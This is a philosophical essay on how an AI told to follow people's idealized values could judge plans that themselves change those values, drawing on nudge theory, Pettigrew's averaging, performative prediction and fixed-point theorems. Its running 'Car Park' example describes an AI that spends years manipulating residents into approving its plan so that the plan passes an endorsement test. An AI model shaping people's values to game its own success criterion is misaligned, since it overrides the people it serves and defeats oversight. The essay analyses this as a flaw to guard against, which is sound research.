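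If there were truths about what is valuable and reflection reliably found them, City and Wild people would probably converge despite their different starting points. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because he thinks nobody has explained why people's beliefs about value would match such truths. The truths could exist without that explanation, but people would also have to find them for their views to converge.

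People might also agree about principles while their tastes still differed. Suppose everyone concluded that what matters is people living in a place they love. City people and Wild people could then judge both plans by the same standard, treating their different tastes as facts about the results of each plan. This would remove the circularity. But people would have to regard their love of forests or theatres as a taste, like a preference for licorice. Someone who thinks an old forest matters whether or not anybody enjoys it won't agree, and life in Wild might well produce more such people.

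Human nature is another possible source of agreement. People have similar bodies and needs, and nearly everyone dislikes pain and wants company. That might rule out some values for almost everybody without settling the rest. Carlsmith describes something similar within one person. He thinks his own possible idealized selves could disagree about a great deal, but that it's unlikely many of them would devote themselves to eating bricks. In the discussion that followed his essay, he called the amount of disagreement an empirical question. He guessed that agents across the multiverse, a far wider group than human beings, would disagree a lot, and that where individuals end up after reflecting would depend a fair amount on where they started. If shared human nature rules out only the extremes, E might protect people from an AI that tried to make them value something horrible, but still leave it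 free to influence which of many decent lives they end up wanting.

There is little evidence on this question. The persuasion experiments show that corrections can undo some false beliefs, but they are weak evidence about the effects of upbringing. Moral philosophers who know each other's arguments well still disagree about whether consequences are all that matter, but they have had only a few decades each, and E might allow thousands of years. Many societies that once accepted slavery now condemn it, which is some evidence of convergence. But those societies traded, argued and fought with one another, so it isn't clear that they would have reached the same view separately. A proper test would need groups that started with different values and reflected for a very long time without contact with one another.

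It also isn't enough for E to produce the same values whatever the AI does. A procedure that turned everyone into a lover of paperclips would do that, and Carlsmith worries about a subtler version, in which some idea takes over everyone who reflects for long enough. To be worth following, E has to erase the differences that the AI caused while preserving what people care about. Information about people's minds after the AI has acted isn't enough to separate the two, because a love of forests that the AI cultivated may be exactly like one that grew without it.

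Convergence would also have to hold for every mind that the AI's options could produce, and a more powerful AI could produce a wider range of minds. Any evidence from human history concerns people with ordinary brains and lifespans. An AI that could end ageing or alter the brain directly could produce people quite unlike anyone who has ever lived, and could change the nature that humans have in common.

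## Can an option be judged by the values it produces?

If reflection leaves City people and Wild people with different values, the AI could stop looking for one set of values and judge each option by the values it produces. An option would then be right if the people who live with it endorse it on reflection. In the earlier notation, option *a* passes this endorsement test, and is self-endorsing, if people with values V_a rank *a* above every alternative.

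This has some appeal, because the people who answer must live with the decision. They know the place from living there, and E has already corrected their mistakes, so ignorance can't explain their answer. City and Wild both pass, so the AI may choose either. That needn't be a fault, since someone choosing between two good careers might also be right either way.

The problem is that the test would also pass a third plan, Car Park, in which the AI paves the whole region and spends twenty years teaching the residents to admire smooth asphalt and neatly painted lines. The AI tells them nothing false, but it makes sure that their most charming neighbours are people who like paving. By the end, the residents score Car Park at 8, City at 3 and Wild at 1, and no amount of reflection changes their scores. Before the AI acted, the same people would have scored Car Park at 0.

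An option can easily pass the test because it can include whatever it takes to make people like it. If the residents would regret Car Park after twenty years of teaching, the AI can plan for thirty. The test therefore rules out only failed indoctrination, which leaves people resentful.

Economists have a similar worry about judging an economy by how well it gives people what they want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. She would instead measure how much a system adds to people's lasting ability to live well, including their ability to run their own lives. Car Park would presumably do badly by that measure. But someone then has to decide what living well means, and an AI meant to follow people's idealized values was supposed to get that answer from them.

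### Nudges that people are glad of

Policymakers have their own version of the endorsement test. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for instance by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, want nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge passes this test if people would assent to it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases. This is very close to applying E to people's minds after the AI has acted.

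The test works well for the menu. Someone who wants a long and healthy life, but tends to take whatever comes first, ends up with the salad, which better serves a goal they already had. They are like Fred when he wanted the diamond and guessed the wrong box.

Sunstein himself later pointed out a problem, in a 2019 paper with the philosopher L. A. Paul. Pettigrew illustrates it with a person who would rather stay child-free because they value their friends, their volunteering and having money to give away. The government nudges them into adopting a child. They come to love the child and prefer being a parent, so they are glad of the nudge and it passes the test. But the government pushed them towards a goal they didn't have, knowing that adopting would change their goals.

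Another, more disturbing case of his is adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Deborah would much rather wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other, even the healthy child she would have had later. She will be glad she conceived when she did, but that is a bad reason to do it. Harman calls this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, and it can be a good way to decide other things, such as whether to go for a run.

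One natural fix is to ask people both before and after their values change. Car Park then fails because the original residents score it at 0. Wild also fails because the same residents prefer City to Wild by 6 to 4. That leaves only City. Pettigrew considers this fix for nudges and thinks it still has a problem. In the example, it gives the original residents a veto however weak their preference is. If they had preferred City by only 5.1 to 5, Wild would still fail, even though people living with Wild would prefer it by 9 to 2.

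Another repair is to ask people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of what they chose. Pettigrew suggests this because some people want to make their own choices even if they choose badly. A parent could adore their child and still resent the government for nudging them. Car Park people could enjoy the asphalt and resent the twenty years of teaching. This stricter test would catch some manipulation, but an AI that can teach people to love asphalt can probably also teach them to be grateful for the lessons.

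The economist Robert Sugden objects to Sunstein's test for a different reason. People's preferences often change with how a choice is presented, so they may have no settled judgement for the test to rely on. One of Pettigrew's examples supports him. Someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. They would rather have the money now, because they care much less about their retired self. Whether they would assent to the nudge after ideal reflection depends on whether caring so little about one's own future is a mistake that such reflection removes. Philosophers and economists disagree about that.

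Sunstein replied that the test gives a clear answer in a great many cases. Often people know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a satnav does, or they know that their willpower is weak and welcome the help. He conceded that the test doesn't give a single answer when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. The choice between City and Wild has both problems. For such cases, Sunstein suggested looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when nobody nudges them. In the region, only the people who were there before the AI acted could make that choice, so his second suggestion leads back to the starting values.

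Sugden would instead judge a plan by how much opportunity it gives people to get whatever they turn out to want. This favours a smaller city and a large forest, so that people can move between them. It is a sensible hedge, and nobody has to decide whose values are correct. But land is limited, and a forest that the AI has cleared may take centuries to grow back. The opportunity to live in the forest is also worth less to people whose upbringing has ensured that they will never want to.

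The comparison with nudges fails when an AI has much more influence than a nudge does. Someone who writes a menu affects one lunch, and the diner can judge the menu by values that came from family, friends and the rest of life. An AI that plans where people live and whom they meet also influences the values they would use to judge it.

### Can building City make it right to build City?

The instruction to do what people will want on reflection could also mean that the AI should judge every option by the values people actually end up with. This reading is easy to confuse with the endorsement test. Under this reading, whether it is right to build City depends on whether the AI builds it. If the AI builds City, people end up with City values, and by those values City was right and Wild would have been wrong. If it leaves the region wild, they end up with values by which Wild was right and City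 would have been wrong.

Many philosophers find this unacceptable. In 1995, Erik Carlson stated a principle that rules it out, usually called normative invariance. In Gustafsson's version, from *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* (2019), whether an act available to an agent is right or wrong doesn't depend on which of the available acts the agent performs.

The endorsement test satisfies this principle. City passes because the people it would produce would prefer it, and Wild passes for the same reason. Both facts hold whatever the AI builds, so the test's results don't depend on what the AI does. But this works only because the test uses a different group of people to judge each option.

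The case for normative invariance is that people need a standard before they act. An AI that is still deciding gets no help from being told that City will have been right if it builds City and wrong if it doesn't. A standard that depends on the choice also lets a planner justify any project that changes people enough by completing it.

Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not paradoxical in itself for an act's rightness to depend on whether someone performs it. Gustafsson agrees that such cases needn't worry us much as long as the theory is satisfiable, meaning that in any situation with a finite number of options, at least one wouldn't be wrong if the agent took it. Satisfiability matters because a theory can't guide people if they can't comply with it.

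In his main example of the more serious failure, a selfish person is choosing between banking and voluntary work, and will in fact choose banking. They won't give any of their money away, so they would do more good as a volunteer, and banking is therefore wrong. But they would have chosen voluntary work only if they had been less selfish, and in that case they would have done even more good by becoming a banker and donating the money. Voluntary work would then have been wrong too. Whichever they choose, they should have chosen the other. Gustafsson uses this example against a familiar moral theory, on which an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would have a better outcome.

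City and Wild have the opposite problem. The AI complies with the instruction to follow the values people end up with whether it builds City, builds Car Park or leaves the region wild. The instruction can be satisfied without contradiction, so Bykvist's defence succeeds to that extent. But it gives the AI no reason to choose one option over another, because a standard can guide a choice only if it is possible both to meet it and to fail it.

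In other cases, people cannot meet a requirement to choose an option they will favor afterward. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist imagines that you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will prefer being unmarried, and if you stay unmarried, you will prefer being married. Either choice is a mistake by the preferences you end up with.

He concludes that only how you feel about the life you lead matters, so how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. For the region, this means ignoring City people's opinion of Wild and Wild people's opinion of City. The only scores left are the 7 that City people give City and the 9 that Wild people give Wild, so Wild is better. This answer is definite and doesn't depend on what the AI then does.

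It also has the strange consequence that Wild would have been better for City people, even though they prefer City by 7 to 5, with full information and after long reflection. So people's preferences can't both determine what is good for them and always favour whatever is better for them. Someone could accept this and say that preferences show only how good a life is for the person living it. But that brings back the problem of comparing scores across populations, and an AI could score well by producing people who are easy to please.

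### Averaging earlier and later values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew asks which values someone should use to make a choice that will change those values. In one example, Aneri has offers to train as a police officer and to work in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions, but police work would leave her very little room to make her own decisions, so conservation would suit her better at present. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and the job will then fit her very slightly better than conservation fits her now.

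Pettigrew suggests that a person in this position should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and choose on behalf of the group. They should use their present beliefs about the world and a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. Utilities are numbers that measure how much someone values an outcome, like the scores for City and Wild.

Applied to the region, with *w* as the weight on the starting values, the score of option *a* is

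w × V_0(a) + (1 − w) × V_a(a).

V_0(a) is the score the original residents give *a*, and V_a(a) is the score given by the people *a* produces. The last two columns use different weights.

| Plan | Score from original residents | Score from the people it produces | Average if w = 0.7 | Average if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Wild | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Car Park | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

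City scores higher than Wild if the original residents have more than half the weight, and lower if they have less. At exactly half, both plans score 6.5.

This improves on the endorsement test. Car Park passes that test, whereas here the original residents' score of zero puts it last with either set of weights. But the protection is limited. Suppose the AI teaches people to score Car Park at 10, and the original residents have a tenth of the weight. Car Park then scores 9.0, Wild 8.5 and City 6.9. Even a careful person could choose a weight that small. If every year of life counted equally, one year before the AI acted would get about 3% of the weight and the thirty years afterwards would get the rest.

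Averaging also does not remove decision-dependence. The AI judges City by a mixture of V_0 and V_City, and Wild by a mixture of V_0 and V_Wild. Giving the original residents more weight makes these mixtures more alike, but they become identical only if *w* is 1, which means using the starting values alone, or if the later values are the same whatever the AI does.

The AI could judge every plan by the same standard if it averaged over all the populations it might produce, including those that will never exist. With equal weight on V_0, V_City and V_Wild, City scores 5 and Wild scores 6. But suppose the AI could also carry out either of two paving plans, each of which would produce people with the Car Park values. Including both populations lowers City to 4.2 and Wild to 4.0, so City wins. The ranking changes just because the AI has two ways to produce people who dislike Wild even more than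 City, though it has used neither and may not intend to. Bykvist would presumably object as well, since this average counts people's opinions of lives they never led.

All these averages assume that scores from different selves can be put on a common scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether they can. One method he discusses is the zero-one rule, which rescales each self's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If City and Wild are the only options, each gets 1 from its own people, but the original residents give City 1 and Wild 0. City then wins as long as the original residents have any weight, whereas with the scores in the table they needed more than half the weight.

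The second part of the book is about how to set the weights. Aneri can decide how much her future self should count, and if she gets it wrong, the harm falls mostly on her. But the region's residents would each have to live with weights that somebody chose for everyone. They could vote on the weights, but City people and Wild people might vote differently, so the result could depend on when the AI held the vote.

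*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies Pettigrew's averaging to an AI whose own utilities can change, in the hope of making it corrigible, or willing to let people correct it. An AI that gives some weight to the utilities it would have after a correction has less reason to resist one. Giving weight to those later utilities is a way of deferring to people, because they are the ones making the change. But if the AI is changing people's values, giving weight to the later values rewards it for its own influence.

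### Representatives who help form their constituency

Democracies have long had a similar circularity. People usually judge elected representatives by whether they respond to what their constituents want. The political theorist Lisa Disch points out that constituents often form those wants in response to what politicians tell them, and may come to see themselves as a group for the same reason. Suppose a party starts campaigning for "hard-pressed commuters". People who had never thought much about their drive to work begin to feel they share a grievance and to want a motorway. The party builds one and they re-elect it. It has responded to what its voters wanted, but its own campaign led them to want it.

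Campaigning and persuading are part of a representative's job, and without them many people would have no political voice, so Disch doesn't conclude that representation is a fraud. She asks whether the process as a whole encourages the people represented to object, and whether their objections are taken seriously. On this view, how we judge the motorway party depends partly on whether opponents of the road could reach the commuters and win some of them over.

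For the region, that means asking how people came to their values and whether they could still change course. Can City people hear a good case for Wild, organise in support of it and get part of the city turned back into wetland? Did anyone argue against asphalt during the twenty years before Car Park? The table of scores doesn't cover these questions. Two populations could have exactly the same idealized values even if one reached them through open argument and the other never heard any dissent.

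This is a better guide than asking whether people are glad afterwards, but it relies on conditions that usually hold in politics and might not hold under a powerful AI. Politicians have rivals who gain by finding discontented people and stirring them up. They also face elections, and none of them controls more than a small part of what shapes their voters. An AI that ran the region alone could predict an objection years in advance and arrange people's lives so that it never occurred to anyone. If nobody protested, that would be very weak evidence that people had been free to object.

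In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a proposal that would restore part of this competition. They think it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person's preferences once those preferences change. They would have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards. They also want many AI systems serving different purposes, with no single system aligned to the preferences of all humanity.

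A good assistant presumably wouldn't spend twenty years teaching a client to love asphalt, even if the client would be grateful. A rule against this would exclude Car Park without anyone having to compare scores. A second AI working for the critics of City could also help them make their case. But if people renegotiate the rule every ten years, AI systems will already have influenced the later negotiators, who may see less need for it.

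## Does a self-consistent idealized volition exist, and is there only one?

City and Wild both pass the endorsement test because the people living with each would choose it again on reflection. If the scores in the example were different, only one option might pass, or neither. The idealization procedure E raises a similar problem. Its designers could let people decide how to reflect, but they would then need a procedure that people would still choose after going through it, and there might be several such procedures or none.

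A fixed point of a rule is anything that the rule leaves unchanged. If the rule is to square a number, 0 and 1 are fixed points. If the rule is to add one, there are none. Two rules matter here:

- **Options.** Start with an option, work out what people would be like after it, idealize them with E, and find the option they rank best. A self-endorsing option is a fixed point of this rule.
- **Procedures.** Start with an idealization procedure, apply it to people, and find the procedure that these idealized people would choose. The procedure is self-endorsing if they choose the one that idealized them.

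Either rule can have a fixed point when the other has none. For example, wherever people had lived, they might all agree about how to reflect but still wish they lived somewhere else.

### Always wanting the other place

Suppose people tire of whatever they have. After years in City they long for quiet, and after years in Wild they long for company. These are their scores after E has corrected their mistakes.

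| Whose idealized values | Score for City | Score for Wild |
|---|---|---|
| People after City | 4 | 7 |
| People after Wild | 8 | 3 |

Neither option is self-endorsing. If the AI builds City, the residents prefer Wild by 7 to 4. If it leaves the region wild, they prefer City by 8 to 3.

Yudkowsky calls this muddle, and his example is a banana that people want only when they don't have it. He distinguishes muddle from spread, his word for unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Better prediction can reduce spread but not muddle. An AI that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly would predict that people will be dissatisfied whether or not they have the banana.

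E might remove some of this dissatisfaction. People who always imagine that life is better elsewhere could learn this about themselves and allow for it. But wanting a change needn't be a mistake. Someone who knows exactly what salty and sweet foods taste like may still want something sweet after eating something salty.

Yudkowsky accepts that humankind may not want anything coherent. In that case, he would let the AI try extrapolating further, or in a different order, but it must not force an answer. If those attempts fail, the AI should stop. This is a sensible precaution, but stopping also affects what people want. If the AI does nothing, the region stays wild, and its residents will prefer City by 8 to 3.

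The definition doesn't guarantee that a self-endorsing option exists. Suppose the AI has *n* plans, and each would produce people whose favourite is equally likely to be any of the *n*. On average, one plan is self-endorsing, but the chance that none is self-endorsing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two plans, 35% for ten and about 37% when *n* is very large. Real tastes aren't random, so these figures don't estimate how often this would happen.

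A longer list of plans can also help. People who get restless might be happy spending ten years in each place, and might choose that arrangement again after living with it. The AI could also build on only part of the land.

### Building on part of the land

Let *p* be the share of the region that the AI builds on, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Let f(p) be the share that people would want on reflection after living with *p*. A share is self-endorsing if f(p) = p. The table gives four possible forms of f. "Repeated adjustment" means that the AI builds what people want, waits for their values to change, and then builds what they want next.

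| f(p) | Self-endorsing shares | Result of repeated adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.5p | 0.6 | Approaches 0.6 from any start |
| 1 − p | 0.5 | Swings back and forth, unless it starts at 0.5 |
| 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Approaches 0 from below 0.5, and 1 from above it |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | Swings between 0 and 1 |

With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, more building makes people want somewhat less of it. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.5p gives 0.6, and the AI could also find this value by trial. If it builds on 0.2 of the land, people want 0.8. If it then builds on 0.8, they want 0.5, and the next two adjustments lead them to want 0.65 and then 0.575. Each adjustment halves the distance to 0.6.

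With f(p) = 1 − p, people who have 0.2 want 0.8, and people who have 0.8 want 0.2. An AI that keeps giving people what they ask for will switch between the two forever, even though 0.5 would satisfy everyone. An AI that moved only halfway towards what people asked for would go straight from 0.2 to 0.5. An AI that can predict people's values can skip the trials and solve p = 1 − p before cutting down any trees.

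These formulas also leave out people's history, which is a problem for trials on real people. People who have always lived with 0.8 may want something different from people who got 0.8 after ten years of 0.2, but f(p) is the same for both. A share that is self-endorsing for lifelong residents might therefore not satisfy people who reached it after five rounds of rebuilding.

With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, people come to want more of whatever they mostly have. If the AI starts at 0.4, repeated adjustment takes the share to about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, and on towards 0, while a start at 0.6 leads to about 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, and on towards 1. Through this path dependence, two regions that start at 49% and 51% end up at opposite extremes, with contented people in both. The share 0.5 is also self-endorsing, but it is unstable, since any small disturbance sends the region towards 0 or 1.

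In the last version, people want to build on everything until half the land is built on, and then want to build on nothing. No share satisfies them. One person might be like this, but people in a large population would probably change their minds at different points. Suppose those points are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and E averages what everyone wants. The average then falls gradually from 1 to 0, and building on half the land is self-endorsing, although no individual would choose it. If E takes a majority vote instead, the group's answer flips once half the people have changed their minds, and there is no fixed point. So the existence of a fixed point can depend on how E combines people's wishes.

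### When a fixed point must exist

Brouwer's theorem applies to a function that sends every point of a set to a point in the same set. The function has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, and if the set is finite-dimensional, is bounded, includes its own boundary, and contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

The shares from 0 to 1 form such a set, and a graph shows why the theorem holds for them. The fixed points are where the curve of f meets the diagonal, where f(p) = p. At p = 0, the curve starts on or above the diagonal because people can't want less than 0. At p = 1, it ends on or below the diagonal because they can't want more than 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The theorem doesn't give the number of fixed points or a way to find them.

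Kakutani's theorem covers people who would be equally happy with several shares. For every *p*, there must be at least one share they would accept, and if they would accept two shares, they must also accept every share between them. If the shares they accept approach a limit as *p* approaches some value, they must also accept that limit at that value.

Suppose the people who change their minds at half can't decide, when exactly half the land is built on, between building on all of it and none of it. If they would also accept any amount in between, building on half is self-endorsing. If they would accept only the extremes, Kakutani's condition fails and there is no fixed point.

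Banach's theorem has a stronger condition. The function must bring points closer together, so that for some number *k* below 1, the outputs for any two points are at most *k* times as far apart as the points themselves. If the set also has no missing limit points, the theorem gives a stronger conclusion, that there is exactly one fixed point and applying the function repeatedly approaches it from any starting point. The function 0.9 − 0.5p meets the condition with *k* = 0.5, but 1 − p does not, because it leaves distances unchanged.

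Idealized values might not meet any of these conditions. An AI can vary land, money or working hours smoothly, but it can't carry out half of a decision to move a capital city. Continuity is also doubtful, because people's favourite option can jump even if their values change smoothly. Suppose they score an all-city region at 5.01, an all-wilderness region at 5.00 and any mixture at 3. A slightly different upbringing could reverse the first two scores and switch their favourite from all city to all wilderness. This wouldn't happen if people had a single favourite share of city and liked other shares less the further they were from it.

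Reflection could add jumps of its own. In the toy model where each round of reflection doubles a person's leaning, people who start just on either side of zero end up infinitely far apart if reflection never stops.

Whether Banach's condition holds depends on how strongly the AI's choices affect people's values. If the effect is small, *k* could be well below 1. If the AI runs the schools and decides who lives near whom, *k* could be above 1. A more powerful AI therefore has less reason to assume that there is a single answer, although failing the condition doesn't prove that there are several. For example, the function 1 − p fails it but has only one fixed point.

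### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists encountered this problem with public forecasts, which can become wrong by changing people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the discussion to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in the 1920s that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason.

Suppose a mayor's supporters are less likely to vote if they expect her to win easily, so that if a published forecast says she will get P% of the vote, she actually gets (84 − P/2)%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 54%, but a forecast of 56% would be correct.

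Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that correct public forecasts are possible in principle, using prices as their example. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both arguments use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the outcome is a continuous and bounded function of the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

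Finding that forecast is harder. Forecasters would have to know the whole function, including how much people will believe them, so Palacio-Vera notes that they might never find the right number. An AI looking for a self-endorsing plan would need equally detailed knowledge of how each plan changes people.

In a 1998 newspaper letter headed *In short*, the mathematician John Barrow objected to Simon's argument because Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things such as choices. Strictly speaking he is right, since a person casts one vote or none. But with a million voters deciding separately, the result changes in steps of 0.0001 percentage points, so some forecast will be very nearly correct. Barrow's objection matters more when an AI must choose between City and Wild, with no option in between.

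Difficulties arise even in markets that change smoothly. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera also distinguishes two kinds of people a forecaster may face. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like customers joining a run on a bank. The outcome tends to settle if there are enough hermits, but when nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true simply because people believe it.

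People who come to like whatever most of the region already has are similar to trackers. If an AI announced that everyone would end up loving City, the announcement might encourage these people to start loving it. The prediction would then be correct, but this wouldn't show that their earlier values favoured City.

### Retraining on people the model has changed

Machine-learning researchers study the same kind of feedback. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each time the bank retrains its model on new data, that data comes from customers whom the previous model affected.

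Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things the bank might want. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when the bank tests each model on the data that model produces. For the region, a stable plan is self-endorsing, while an optimal plan has the highest score when each plan is scored by the people it has shaped.

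One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To put numbers on this, suppose a forecast of 50% makes the coin land heads 70% of the time, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that by two points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, which makes the coin land heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

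Perdomo and colleagues also use the jump from 1 to 0 at one half as an example with no stable prediction, although one half is still the optimal prediction. Similarly, in the region with restless residents, City people give City a 4 and Wild people give Wild a 3. City is therefore optimal if those scores are comparable, but City people would still rather have Wild.

Their main result is a condition under which repeated retraining settles on one stable model. It uses three quantities:

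- ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ is how strongly the model's loss, which measures its errors, curves upwards around its lowest point.
- β is how quickly the slope of that loss can change when the model or the data change.

If ε is less than γ/β, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it. The proof uses Banach's theorem, with εβ/γ as the value of *k*. So retraining settles if the model's influence is weak enough compared with how clearly one model fits the data better than others.

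Weak influence alone doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle. In one counterexample, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature to favour a moderate answer. Retraining then swings between −1 and 1 forever, however small the influence ε is, even though 0 is stable. People who barely care which plan they get might behave similarly, since a tiny influence could reverse their choice.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that at least one stable model exists under weaker conditions. The possible models must form a closed and bounded set, the loss must be convex and continuous, and the data must not shift abruptly when the model changes. Like Brouwer's theorem, this result does not guarantee that there is only one stable model or that a search will find one.

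If the loss curves enough and doesn't change too quickly with the data, stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak. The largest possible distance between them grows in proportion to ε, so they may be far apart when influence is strong. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge to the model with the highest error. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), states that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. A plan for the region could be self-endorsing just because its people score it at 2 and every alternative at 1.

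Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters do not need continuity if they randomize. Outcomes only have to lie within fixed limits. His method draws at random from a list of earlier prediction rules, and these forecasts match the outcomes on average, even within many subgroups.

This works for the people who change their minds at a forecast of one half. If a forecaster switches at random between one half and just under one half, the outcomes switch between 0 and 1. The forecasts and outcomes both average about one half, but each forecast is wrong by about one half.

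That might be acceptable over thousands of forecasts, but it wouldn't help people in one region. An AI could build on half the land in some regions and just under half in others. This would match people's wishes on average, even though the residents of every region wanted either all of their land built on or none of it. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass all his tests for accuracy and still have the worst possible error when judged by performative optimality.

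If there are several fixed points, a forecaster trying to get the best score may also prefer some to others. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) looks for arrangements that don't create such a preference. One is a prediction market in which each trader has little weight, so the market's predictions are close to a fixed point. A single AI planning a whole region doesn't meet that condition, because it has a great deal of weight.

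### Getting used to a place

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asks how to judge an economy that changes people's preferences, and he has a solution for one kind of change. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he calls preferences adaptive if getting used to something never turns people against it. So if people used to City prefer Wild, people used to Wild must also prefer it to City.

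The original residents of City and Wild fit this description because each group prefers what it has. The restless residents don't, and von Weizsäcker calls preferences like theirs anti-adaptive.

He doesn't think there is a workable way to compare two states directly when each produces people who prefer it. Instead, he judges each change separately and counts it as an improvement if people prefer the new situation by the tastes they have when the change happens. By this standard, restless people can keep improving their situation forever while moving back and forth between the same two states. They welcome the move from City to Wild by 7 to 4, get used to Wild, and then welcome the move back by 8 to 3.

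Von Weizsäcker studied the problem for two goods in 1971, and his 2005 paper extends the results to more goods, which many theorists had doubted was possible. If improvements never lead back to where they started, then under certain further conditions every situation can be given a number, which he calls its quasi-utility. One situation has a higher number than another exactly when people can reach it from the other by improvements. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) and *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he argues that improvements can never lead back to where they started if and only if preferences are adaptive.

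Ruling out circles would also guarantee a self-endorsing option. Suppose an AI has a finite list of plans and keeps switching to whichever one the current residents like best. Eventually it must stop or return to a plan it has already left. If circles are ruled out, it must stop, and it can only stop at a plan whose residents wouldn't choose another.

However, von Weizsäcker's theorem assumes, among other things, that preferences are continuous, and it deals with amounts of goods, which can change gradually. When there are only a few separate plans, even adaptive preferences can lead from one plan to the next and back to the first. Suppose the AI can also turn the region into Farm.

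| Whose idealized values | City | Farm | Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| People after City | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| People after Farm | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| People after Wild | 7 | 3 | 6 |

City people prefer Farm to City by one point, and once they are used to Farm, they prefer it to City by three. The same happens when Farm people move to Wild and when Wild people move to City. Getting used to each place makes people like it more, as the definition requires. But no plan is self-endorsing, because City people would choose Farm, Farm people would choose Wild, and Wild people would choose City.

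Von Weizsäcker thinks adaptive preferences are realistic and a result of human evolution. Research on habit partly supports him, since people often come to like what they have chosen, but they also get bored. If people do adapt easily, there may be many self-endorsing options, because a population that can learn to love almost any place would endorse almost any plan.

### Procedures that people would choose again

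So far E has stayed the same while the options changed, but people could also choose the idealization procedure. Yudkowsky's reply about wisdom was to start from people as they are and keep asking, and this could apply to procedures too. He writes that the order of evaluation can't be recursive but can "iterate into a steady state".

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with recursion using an invented word. Asking how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier gives you nothing to start from. He says the extrapolation has to start from your current self. He would also have the AI track "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now.

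Starting from the current self gives the question a definite meaning. If there are several self-endorsing procedures, the starting point can also determine which one people reach. But they may never reach any. For example, if the only thing left to decide is how long to reflect, and people always want ten more years however long they have had, the process never ends. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here because the number of years has no upper limit.

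People could also go back and forth. After reflecting alone, they might decide that they needed others to challenge them, and after reflecting together, they might decide that they had only copied each other and should have reflected alone.

The theorems are hard to apply to procedures for reflecting, because it isn't clear what would count as halfway between two procedures, or how similar two must be before they should give similar results. A lottery between procedures would provide something in between, but each person would still go through whichever procedure the lottery picked, and might reject it afterwards.

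Yudkowsky writes that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or may all lead to much the same place. An attractor is a fixed point that repeated adjustment approaches from nearby. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, the shares 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, but only 0 and 1 are attractors. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting procedures and the procedures they lead to, and predict whether humane philosophers would think one was clearly best.

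If several remain, each best by its own standard, he doesn't mind, as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". He points out that small accidents, such as a bird chirping at the programmers' window, could change humanity's future anyway. The programmers can't avoid influencing the outcome, but they can try not to abuse that influence.

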